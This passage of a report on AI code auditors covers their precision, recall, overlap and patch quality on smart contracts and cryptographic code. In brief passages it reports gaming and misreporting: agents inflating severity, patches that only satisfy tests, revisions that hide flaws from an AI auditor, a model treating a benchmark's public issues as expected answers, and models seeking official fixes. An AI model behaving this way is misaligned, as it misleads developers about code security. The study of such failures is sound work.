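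Filtering the reports can also discard real flaws. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real flaws. The 25 false alarms drop to 5, and the 4 real flaws drop to 3.6 on average. Precision rises from 14% to 42%, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. A developer has about 20 fewer reports to read but misses an average of 0.4 more flaws. If each report takes an hour to check, the filter is worth using only if a missed flaw costs less than about 50 hours of the developer's time, and a missed flaw in code that guards a large fund costs far more.

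This trade-off applies to a single auditor as it becomes more or less cautious. A better auditor can find more flaws at the same precision. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on access-control flaws in web applications. Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a precision of 80.0%, but Mythos had a recall of 13.9% and Opus 4.7 had 23.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached a recall of 38.2%, with a precision of 76.5%. If the code had 100 such flaws, Mythos would miss 86 of them and Opus 5 would miss 62. A developer who saw only the reports would not notice that difference, because the two models' reports would be about equally trustworthy.

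### A trial on a contract that people had already reviewed

In March 2026, the nonprofit MAGIC Grants described a trial of V12, an AI auditor made by the security firm Zellic, on a contract that people had already reviewed. V12 had a high benchmark score, but everything it reported on this contract was a false alarm. One of its suggested fixes would have done harm.

A single contract can't establish a tool's precision. If the reviewers had already removed every flaw, any auditor that reported anything would have scored zero. Such code is common because many teams run an AI auditor after a human audit, but a benchmark built from flawed code can't show how a tool behaves on it. Zellic's *Introducing V12* credits the tool with 39 findings in live audits, contests and deployed code, and states that it is not a substitute for an audit. That count doesn't show how many reports people had to read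 to get those findings.

The harmful fix shows that a false alarm can do more than waste reading time, because a developer who trusts it may change correct code. Even when the flaw is real, models often repair it badly. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests, and sometimes they changed what the program did. A change like this made in response to a false alarm adds risk without removing a flaw.

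### Scores that reward frequent flagging

Many tests of vulnerability detection combine precision and recall into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that a model's score for detecting vulnerable functions can depend more on how often it answers "vulnerable" than on whether it can recognise a flaw. They used pairs of C or C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers had fixed it. A model was given one function at a time, without tools, and had to begin its answer with a verdict. It judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

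In a test where half of the functions are vulnerable, a model that flags every function without analysing the code has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on five public benchmarks and on 1,000 pairs from a set they assembled. They tested another 61 open models, all fairly small, on only the pairs. The table gives results on those pairs for five of the seven models, with the flag-everything strategy for comparison.

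| Model | Both functions flagged | Both verdicts right | Both verdicts wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 0.608 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.524 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.667 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, but its score was barely higher than flagging everything would have earned. Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1 and judged more than twice as many pairs correctly. Qwen3-Coder judged about as many pairs correctly as GPT-5.2 did, but its F1 was much lower because it flagged fewer functions.

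The pattern held across all 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets of pairs. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its rank correlation with the share of pairs judged correctly was only 0.16, which is compatible with no relationship.

The share of correct pairs has a weakness of its own. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right, which is more than 65 of the 68 models managed. But a coin would also get both verdicts wrong in 25% of the pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract one share from the other:

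net score = pairs with both verdicts right − pairs with both verdicts wrong

The net score equals recall minus the false-positive rate, so it is zero for any model whose verdicts don't depend on whether the flaw is present. For 37 of the 68 models, the researchers could not distinguish the net score from zero. Grok 4.3 had the highest net score of the seven models on these pairs, 0.22, and GPT-5.2 had 0.09.

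Susan and colleagues tested models on paired smart contracts and reported balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + net score) / 2. Their average of 0.54 on renamed contracts therefore corresponds to a net score of 0.08. Two tests on different kinds of code thus suggest that models working without tools are poor at telling a flawed function from its repaired version.

Of the 68 models, 64 gave the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function the same verdict more often than chance would explain. They seem to have responded to code that both versions share, such as a risky memory operation, rather than to the check that the fix added. An auditor that behaved this way would flag a signature verifier because that kind of code is risky, whether or not the necessary check was there.

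The models' internal activity contained some of the information needed for a better answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on this activity, and it ranked the vulnerable function above the fixed one in a median of 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. The verdicts of the six models they compared did so in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. But the classifier mostly learned to detect added code, and it did little better than chance on 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code.

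The low scores don't show how well agents audit. Some of the flaws can't be recognised without seeing how the rest of the program calls the function, and nobody measured how people would do on the same pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system that judged 64% of one benchmark's pairs correctly by first writing down how the code should behave, much as SPECA does. The problem with the metric is more general, and it affects recall-only scores like EVMbench's even more.

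### The Ethereum Foundation's reproducer rule

The Ethereum Foundation's Protocol Security team runs many agents at once on the network's code and spends most of its effort separating real flaws from convincing false ones. Baxevanis, who described the work in July 2026, compares agents to fuzzers, which produce a crash and a record of where it happened. An agent instead writes a case for the flaw, with the chain of function calls, the harm an attacker could do, a severity rating and often a program that appears to demonstrate the flaw.

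This material makes a report easy to trust even when it is false. In an ordinary bug report, a detailed explanation suggests that somebody spent time investigating. A model can produce that detail as quickly for a false alarm as for a real flaw, so the detail is no longer evidence of investigation. Baxevanis adds that agents tend to raise the severity rating to match how dramatic their description sounds.

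The team therefore requires a description of each candidate that covers the part of the code an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how it might fail and an observable sign of failure, such as a crash or an invalid input the program accepts. A candidate becomes a finding only when it has a reproducer that someone other than the reproducer's author can run against the real code.

Three kinds of false alarm kept recurring:

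- The program crashes in a debug build, which contains extra checks for developers, but not in the version that users run.
- The reproducer constructs an internal value by hand that no outsider could ever supply, because earlier code rejects it.
- A formal proof succeeds, but the statement it proves is trivially true or weaker than the property that mattered.

In each case something ran successfully, so a reproducer that runs is not sufficient evidence. It also has to use the version people deploy and enter through a path an attacker controls. The team separately checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration and how the cost of an attack compares with the damage. A person makes the final decision.

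Baxevanis does not publish the team's acceptance rates because he thinks they would reflect the code under review more than the method. On mature, heavily audited code, almost no candidates survived, as expected when real flaws are rare. The one rate he cites comes from an Anthropic agent that wrote tests for Python software. It produced about a thousand candidate reports, and after ranking, experts judged about 86% of the top tier valid. Ranking kept that tier reliable without requiring every report to meet the same standard, but it left the value of the lower-ranked reports unknown.

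### Real flaws that the rule discards

A study of Rust code provides the best evidence of what a reproducer rule discards. Rust is a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. Libraries called bindings use such sections to let Rust programs use older C libraries, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL. A binding should never let an ordinary Rust program cause a memory error. Rust programmers call a binding that does so "unsound", a separate meaning from the one applied to proof systems that accept false proofs.

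In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit the git2 binding 24 times. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with different instructions, and ran each combination of model and instructions three times. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed all 838 findings without information about which agent had produced them. It classified one as false and left nine undecided.

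That is a remarkably low rate of false alarms, but the standard was lenient. A finding counted as real if it described a defect in the binding, even if the defect was trivial or already listed in the project's public issue tracker. The judge was automated and came from the same company as one of the two auditors. Maintainers' responses to a later audit are better evidence. Momeu and Sen audited 16 widely used Rust libraries and reported 83 findings. The maintainers have fixed 26, including memory errors in how the OpenSSL binding checks certificates, and have rejected none so far.

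Some of the instructions asked agents to support each finding with the strongest evidence the defect allowed, preferably a reproducer. Agents without these instructions often reported real defects with no such evidence. Across the 24 audits, agents made 505 reports of defects that a detection tool had confirmed in at least one audit. In 231 of those reports, the agent had run nothing and relied on reading the code or on an existing public report. A rule requiring a reproducer would have discarded all 231. These counts don't measure precision, because the researchers counted only defects already known to be real.

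The agents also listed suspicions they had decided not to report. Momeu and Sen's judge disagreed with 104 of these 716 decisions, mostly because the suspicion was correct but the agent had failed to build a reproducer. When Opus 5.5 had the full instructions, 28 of the 91 suspicions it left out were real, compared with 13 of 124 without them. The instructions thus raised the share of reports that met all of the study's standards from 51% to 81%, but they also made the agent hold back more real defects.

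Some kinds of flaw are less likely than others to satisfy the rule. Baxevanis warns that agents miss flaws that arise from a sequence of steps, each valid on its own, and calls these flaws the most expensive. His team asks agents to suggest suspicious sequences, then runs them in a separate testing program. Other flaws leave no visible sign. One of the git2 defects let two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. The reproducer ran to the end without error, and only a tool designed to detect such conflicts revealed the problem.

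Cryptographic logic errors, such as the biased random numbers and the gaps in written proofs described earlier, often leave no visible sign either. The natural way to demonstrate a missing check in a proof system is to build a false proof that the verifier accepts, which can be hard. But zkSecurity's AI auditor did produce a minimal working demonstration of the OpenVM pairing flaw, which helped keep the firm's first manual check short.

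A sensible alternative is to use reproducers to decide which reports people read first, rather than which they read at all. When a defect can't be triggered, Momeu and Sen accept weaker evidence: a measurement that shows the problem or, if the defect is a matter of judgement, the record of a separate agent's failed attempt to refute the finding. Their instructions let an agent drop a suspicion only if there is evidence against the defect itself, not because the agent hasn't yet found a trigger. This keeps more real flaws, but people have to read more reports, and the extra ones are the hardest to check.

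### Three models, three lists of findings

Another way to miss fewer flaws is to use several models. Echo, a company that sells hardened software, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same scaffold and validation process. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Mitchell (2026) explains in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the discarded findings were repeats, issues that an attacker could not reach, documented behaviour and false alarms.

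Of the issues, 100 (83%) were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. The cheapest model, GLM-5.3, cost about $22 to run and found validated issues that Mythos, which cost $303, had missed.

Each model ran only once per project, so some of the differences between their results may be due to chance. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened the part of the code that contained it, and GPT-5.6 Sol read that part but was checking for a different kind of attack.

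Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that a finding was real. All three models had initially flagged eight findings in common, but only one of these survived Echo's filtering. The models probably treat similar code patterns as dangerous, so they can raise the same false alarm. Keeping only findings that several models flagged would also have discarded most of the confirmed flaws.

Echo also tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated High or Critical. Of these, 31 worked as claimed, 11 worked but did less damage, and 13 did not work. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 may therefore be real flaws that GLM-5.3 failed to exploit, and a strict reproducer rule would discard real flaws in the same way.

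Other tests also found little overlap between the flaws that different models or groups of agents reported. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, four models reported 53 categories of flaw across two codebases, but only two of those categories appeared in all four models' reports. The reports were not validated, and one model ran on only one of the codebases. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents that coordinated their search found largely different flaws from agents that worked separately.

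### Estimating what nobody found

If two auditors search the same code and report nearly the same flaws, there are probably few others. Low overlap suggests that many remain. If each finds ten flaws and only one is on both lists, each has found a tenth of what the other found, and so probably about a tenth of all the flaws.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for three auditors. Suppose the code has *N* flaws and each auditor has the same chance *p* of finding any of them, independently of the others. The expected numbers are:

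found by one auditor = 3*Np*(1 − *p*)²

found by two auditors = 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)

found by none = *N*(1 − *p*)³

Combining the three gives

found by none = (found by one)² / (3 × found by two)

With Echo's figures, this gives 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167 issues that all three models missed, compared with the 121 that at least one found. The estimate is very sensitive to false alarms, which usually appear on only one model's list and so look like hard-to-find flaws. If half of the 100 single-model issues were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 167 to about 42. The estimate would also be too high if the models specialised in different kinds of flaw.

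The formula can also greatly underestimate how many flaws remain, because some are harder to find than others. The Rust study offers a rough check. When Momeu and Sen gave Opus 5.5 no special instructions, its three audits of git2 found 32 defects that were not already public. Of these, 12 turned up in only one audit, 10 in two and 10 in all three. The formula gives 12² / (3 × 10), or about 5 defects still unfound, but the other 21 audits in the study found 19 more. The first three audits had agreed on the easy defects, which made the search look more complete than it was.

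Across all 24 audits, the agents found 51 defects that were not public. Fifteen of these appeared in only one audit each, so another audit would probably have found more. DeepSeek's three audits without special instructions had no non-public defects in common, partly because one of them only repeated the public issues. In the reasoning recorded for 15 of its 18 audits, DeepSeek wrote that it was taking part in a benchmark, and in several it treated the list of public issues as the expected answers.

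Repeated runs can agree much more closely on familiar flaws. In a JavaScript benchmark by Snyk, 134 of the 158 Claude findings that matched a known answer appeared in all five runs, while its other findings recurred less consistently. A team that discarded every finding that did not recur would lose flaws like the one in wolfSSL that Claude Code found only once in 30 runs.

Momeu and Sen suggest, though they did not test it, that several cheap audits are a better use of money than one long one. When told to find at least 25 defects, DeepSeek found 30, 30 and 22 that were not public in its three audits, compared with 18, 0 and 14 without the target, but it filed 190 reports instead of 87.

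Having people read the reports soon costs more than running the audits. The 24 audits cost $87 in total and produced 838 reports about 116 distinct defects. If a person spent ten minutes on each report, as the SPECA team did for a first check, reading them all would take about 140 hours.

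## AI auditors as a check on AI-written code

When language models both write code and audit it, the auditor may share the author's weaknesses. The argument that this is dangerous has four premises:

1. AI writes much of the code that needs auditing.
2. An AI auditor is prone to miss the kinds of mistake that AI authors make.
3. A clean report from an AI auditor leads people to review the code less carefully, or not at all.
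4. When an AI author revises code until the auditor stops objecting, some revisions hide a flaw from the auditor without removing it.

Little of the evidence for these premises comes from smart contracts or cryptographic code, and some comes from tasks that involve no code.

### AI-written code and the Moonwell loss

Mierczuk and colleagues observe that language models now contribute a significant portion of code, including security patches. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, describes one study in which models produced vulnerable code at rates from 9.8% to 42.1%. Another study tested GPT-4o on C programs, including cryptographic functions, and found that it often left out defensive checks. GPT-4o also wrote a version of the hash function SHA-1 that compiled but gave wrong results.

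GPT-4o is an old model, and a programmer could catch the faulty hash function by comparing its output with published test values. An omitted check, which is a common cause of soundness bugs, is harder to notice because the code still works for honest users.

In February 2026, the lending service Moonwell suffered a loss of about $1.78 million through a pricing error. Its users borrow against collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. The contracts get prices from an oracle, a source of outside data. For cbETH, a token backed by ether, the oracle should have calculated

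dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

A new configuration left out the second factor, according to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026). The oracle therefore priced a token worth roughly $2,200 at about $1.12. Bots repaid small debts and took about 1,096 cbETH in collateral, which left Moonwell with loans that no collateral backed.

Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the error. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that an AI tool at least partly developed the vulnerable changes. Binance reports that analysts found commits co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6, but treats the model's role in the error as unconfirmed. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), states outright that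 the model co-authored the faulty code. A co-author label doesn't show which lines the model wrote, who reviewed them or whether anyone ran an AI auditor.

The February loss is therefore evidence that partly AI-written code controls real money, but not that AI auditors miss AI authors' mistakes. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million in November 2025 after mispricing a different asset. The February price was wrong by a factor of nearly 2,000, so a simple comparison with the market price would have caught the error whether a person or an AI had made it.

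### The cost of shared misses

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the first AI auditor finds 60% of them, leaving 40. If a second auditor also has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, and its misses are independent of the first auditor's, it finds 24 of those 40 and leaves 16. If the second auditor catches only a fifth of the 40, it finds 8 and leaves 32.

The second auditor could have the same recall in both cases. It would leave 32 flaws undetected if it found 8 that the first auditor missed and 52 that the first auditor also found, for a total of 60. A benchmark that reports each auditor's recall separately can't show how many more flaws a second auditor would find.

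A correlation, φ, measures how far the two auditors' misses overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both auditors miss exactly the same flaws. For two auditors with a recall of 60%,

flaws that both miss, out of 100 = 16 + 24φ

The case with 32 flaws left corresponds to a φ of about 0.67.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kamba and Sannai, who developed SPECA, hypothesise that teams writing code with the help of the same few language models may independently introduce the same bugs. Comparing the teams' programs, as Chai does, would then miss those bugs.

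They offer this to explain SPECA's results in the Fusaka contest, where 13 of its 17 valid findings came from comparing Ethereum clients. For example, two clients lacked the same guard, and a missing upper limit in one client led to three more findings.

The contest doesn't confirm the hypothesis. SPECA looked for each mistake in the other clients, so it was likely to produce many findings of this kind anyway. Programmers also made matching mistakes long before they had AI tools. Kamba and Sannai cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that independently written versions of a program often fail together. SPECA is itself an AI auditor, so even if AI tools helped write these bugs, an AI auditor still caught them.

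Measurements of shared mistakes come mainly from models that work as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

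effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. It got 72.0% of the answers right, while the best single model got 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all the models gave the same answer, that answer was right 90.9% of the time. At this level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the panel above about 2.6 independent votes.

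If two auditors each found 60% of flaws and their misses had the same correlation, both would miss about 25 of 100 flaws, compared with 16 if they were independent. Some items are hard for everyone, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. However, the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most of the 100 people rejected.

Using models from two companies to write and audit code may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

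A judge reads a short text that somebody has chosen, while an auditor decides which files to open and what to look for. Auditors may therefore differ from one another more than judges do. In Echo's test, 83% of the issues were found by only one of the three models, but this lack of overlap doesn't show how many flaws all three missed.

A direct test would have several models write the same contracts or cryptographic routines, then audit their own code and one another's. Experts would determine which flaws the code actually contains. If each model's recall were lower on its own code than on equally difficult code by others, that would solidly support the concern about shared blind spots. Nobody appears to have published such a test for contracts or cryptographic code.

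### Clean reports and human review

A clean report is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose half of all contracts contain one serious flaw, and an AI auditor finds 60% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that a contract is flawed falls from 50% to 29%. A second clean report lowers it to 14% if the two auditors miss flaws independently of each other. If the second auditor catches only a fifth of the flaws the first one misses, the chance is still 24%.

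Livshits makes a similar point about automated attackers, programs that try to break the code, which may find nothing because they didn't reach the flaw. He also argues that developers who rely on AI to write code tend to accept all of its changes, which would make them poor reviewers of its work. But he doesn't measure this habit, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams working on smart contracts or cryptographic code review it less after an AI auditor reports no flaws.

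In Dedaub's eight repeat audits of smart contracts, none of the AI agents found 29 of the 61 serious flaws that human auditors had reported, so those flaws would have remained if the agents had replaced the humans. A team can avoid this risk by running the AI auditor after the manual review, as Nethermind did in 29 of its audits, so that the AI's report can't influence the human auditors.

### Code that only satisfies the checker

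Suppose an AI author receives the first auditor's reports on 60 of the 100 flaws and revises the code until the auditor reports nothing. If one revision in ten hides the flaw without removing it, 54 flaws are gone and 46 remain, made up of the 40 the auditor missed and the 6 that were hidden. The auditor can't detect any of these, so another clean report from it would give no new information.

AI-written code can pass a check without being correct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the ones it studied. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. The gap was larger for contract code in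 CyberChainBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped nearly every attack, but only 1.1% of the patches also let ordinary transactions through.

The problem also affects tests of security patches. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that a patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

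In a study 1Password published in August 2026, Mierczuk and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each correct fix required changes in several places. The researchers varied the instructions and how freely the models could explore and test, and collected 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

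In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the vulnerability cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but also changed other program behavior, and 53.9% left it in place, added a new one, or both. 1Password deliberately put wrong information in some of the instructions. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the instructions were correct and 15% when they were wrong about the cause or the fix.

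More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile. For a vulnerability in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the models often wrote patches that altered certain characters in the user's input before it reached an unsafe component. Such a patch may block the attack in the test but leave others possible. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

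Trail of Bits, a security firm, disputes these figures and argues that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm objects that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models didn't use their highest reasoning settings. Trail of Bits calculated that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the supplied attack. The firm acknowledges that this figure greatly overstates the rate of complete repair, because a patch can block one attack without removing the vulnerability.

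Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, whose patches Mierczuk and colleagues criticised, and had previously employed the researchers, as Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Even so, 86% of patches blocked the attack and 46% counted as fixes, a gap one would expect if many patches only satisfied the check. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of patches.

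The study also had the two models grade their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the paper's later pages, notes that the grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, a direct comparison with the corrected code revealed a bug in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

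The graders may have missed the bug because they had instructions to treat the kernel maintainers' original fix as correct, and that fix contained the same bug. A human grader with the same instructions might have missed it too, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that the authors and graders share a blind spot.

Other tests found higher success rates. Wheeler reports that the best agent in PatchBench, a benchmark of flaws in C and C++ code, correctly fixed 59% of them. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best setups in early 2026 correctly fixed about 45 of 63 flaws. Team Atlanta chose its flaws for variety rather than difficulty, while the 1Password study included only complex ones. None of these tests focused on smart contracts or proof systems, so they give only indirect evidence about how well AI would repair a soundness bug.

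### Better auditors and human mistakes

AI auditors are improving quickly. In Dedaub's audits of Solidity code, the median setup's recall rose from 23% to 45% in about four months. If a single auditor reached 84% recall, it would miss 16 of the 100 flaws in the earlier example, the same number as two independent auditors with 60% recall each.

Better models don't make a second auditor more independent. Hossain and colleagues found the strongest correlations among the most accurate models, so these models may miss the same flaws. Attackers also benefit from better models. Livshits warns that code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. This is a particular problem for smart contracts that developers can't change after deployment.

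Human reviewers also miss flaws. Experts missed the flaw in Zcash's Orchard circuit for four years, and the Linux maintainers introduced a bug in their first fix. The 1Password study had no human programmers for comparison, so it can't show that people would have written better patches. In Dedaub's repeat audits, AI agents found 16 serious flaws that the human auditors had missed. Each kind of auditor caught some flaws the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

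People can also check AI-written code without relying on a model's opinion, by running a reproducer, comparing independent implementations or having a program verify a mathematical proof. In response to the 1Password study, Anthropic similarly recommended verifying patches by running the code instead of inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers.

### Trail of Bits' Miden audit

AI can help people build such checks. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a new zkVM. In late 2025, Miden's team asked the firm to review parts of the system before launch, including a core library of cryptographic routines. The library was written in Miden assembly, which the auditors had never seen and which had almost no developer tools.

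Miden assembly is hard to read because Miden is a stack machine. Its instructions take unnamed values from the top of a stack and put their results back there. An addition instruction, for instance, replaces the top two numbers with their sum. To understand a line of code, a reader has to work out what the earlier lines left on the stack.

Miden's developers were still finishing the code, so the auditors had six months to prepare. They had agents build four tools:

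- A language server adds features such as code navigation to a code editor. Claude built a working prototype within a few days, and the team later made it show how each instruction changes the stack.
- A decompiler translates the assembly into more readable code.
- A static analysis engine looks for problems in the assembly code.
- A model of the part of Miden that executes programs, written for the proof checker Lean, makes it possible to prove statements about Miden code.

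The decompiler took the most work, with more than 100 AI-generated commits over several months. Some routines don't declare how many inputs they take, and a loop can leave a different number of values on the stack each time it runs. The team therefore aimed to translate only part of the language and get that part right, because a wrong translation could mislead a reviewer.

Claude planned and wrote the decompiler, and Codex reviewed it. The agents could also compare the decompiler's output with the original code. After each new feature, they decompiled a random selection of routines and looked for differences in meaning. The team turned every error they found into a permanent test.

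The tools found real security flaws. In one case, the code didn't validate an input that the prover supplied. A malicious prover could have used this to forge signatures in Falcon, a post-quantum scheme, and steal users' funds. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness for a large component of the core library.

The results don't show how much the tools improved the audit, because that would require a comparable audit without them. A bug in a tool could also have hidden a flaw in Miden. This risk is smaller when people use the tools to read the code than when they accept an AI auditor's verdict, because they can still check a suspicious result against the source. The 95 proofs provide stronger assurance because Lean checked every step.

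### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and other programs can recheck the proof independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). A model can write an invalid argument that persuades another model, but the kernel will reject it.

However, a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Take the faulty verifier for composite numbers described earlier, which fails to check that both factors are greater than 1. A programmer might try to prove this statement about it:

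if the verifier accepts *a* and *b* for *n*, then *a* × *b* = *n*

The statement is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Yet the verifier still accepts 1 and 13 as proof that 13 is composite. The programmer should have tried to prove a different statement:

if the verifier accepts *a* and *b* for *n*, then *n* is composite

This statement is false for the faulty verifier, so nobody could prove it, and the attempt would probably reveal the missing check. But if the same model wrote both the verifier and the statement, it might leave the same requirement out of both, in which case the proof would succeed despite the flaw.

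Real cryptographic code raises the same issue. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes translating parts of RISC Zero and Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, from Rust into Lean. One Plonky3 function decides how much to shrink the data in each round of a proof. An AI system called Aleph proved that the function's result never exceeds a set maximum and that, in the final rounds, the function never shrinks the data past its target size. Soundness depends on both limits, but a function that always returned zero would also satisfy them.

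In this project, AI systems handled routine steps well, including simple arithmetic and proofs that followed the structure of the code. People still had to decide what to prove and find the facts that stay true each time a loop runs. They also had to trust the translation. Other researchers had found that one of the translation tools, Hax, doesn't always preserve the meaning of Rust code, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions. The Miden proofs similarly depend on whether the agents' model of Miden matches the real system.

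Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to check the statements for a full cryptographic protocol. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. To help reviewers, Claude made a document that showed each English statement beside its Lean version.

AI has also begun to write code and prove it correct. De Moura describes a general-purpose model that converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. A researcher at zkSecurity has agents write programs for zkVMs directly in the processor's assembly language and prove them correct in Lean. These projects don't need an AI auditor to decide whether the code satisfies the statement being proved.

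Livshits doubts that proofs will suit developers who let AI do most of the work. Unless the process is fully automatic, these developers will repeatedly have to approve statements and resolve ambiguities, and they may accept whatever the model proposes. He would prefer to enforce security rules while the model generates the code. This could work for general rules, such as checking the bounds of every array. A rule that applies to only one proof system would be harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to recognise that the system needed it.

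Proofs also cover only the parts and versions of the code that they describe. StarkWare had verified some of its circuits in Lean, as Axiom reports, but a reorganisation of the code in June 2026 still introduced a flaw. A team can have a computer recheck its existing proofs after every change, which is much cheaper than a new human audit. But code that the proofs don't cover needs other checks, such as the AI audit that found StarkWare's flaw.
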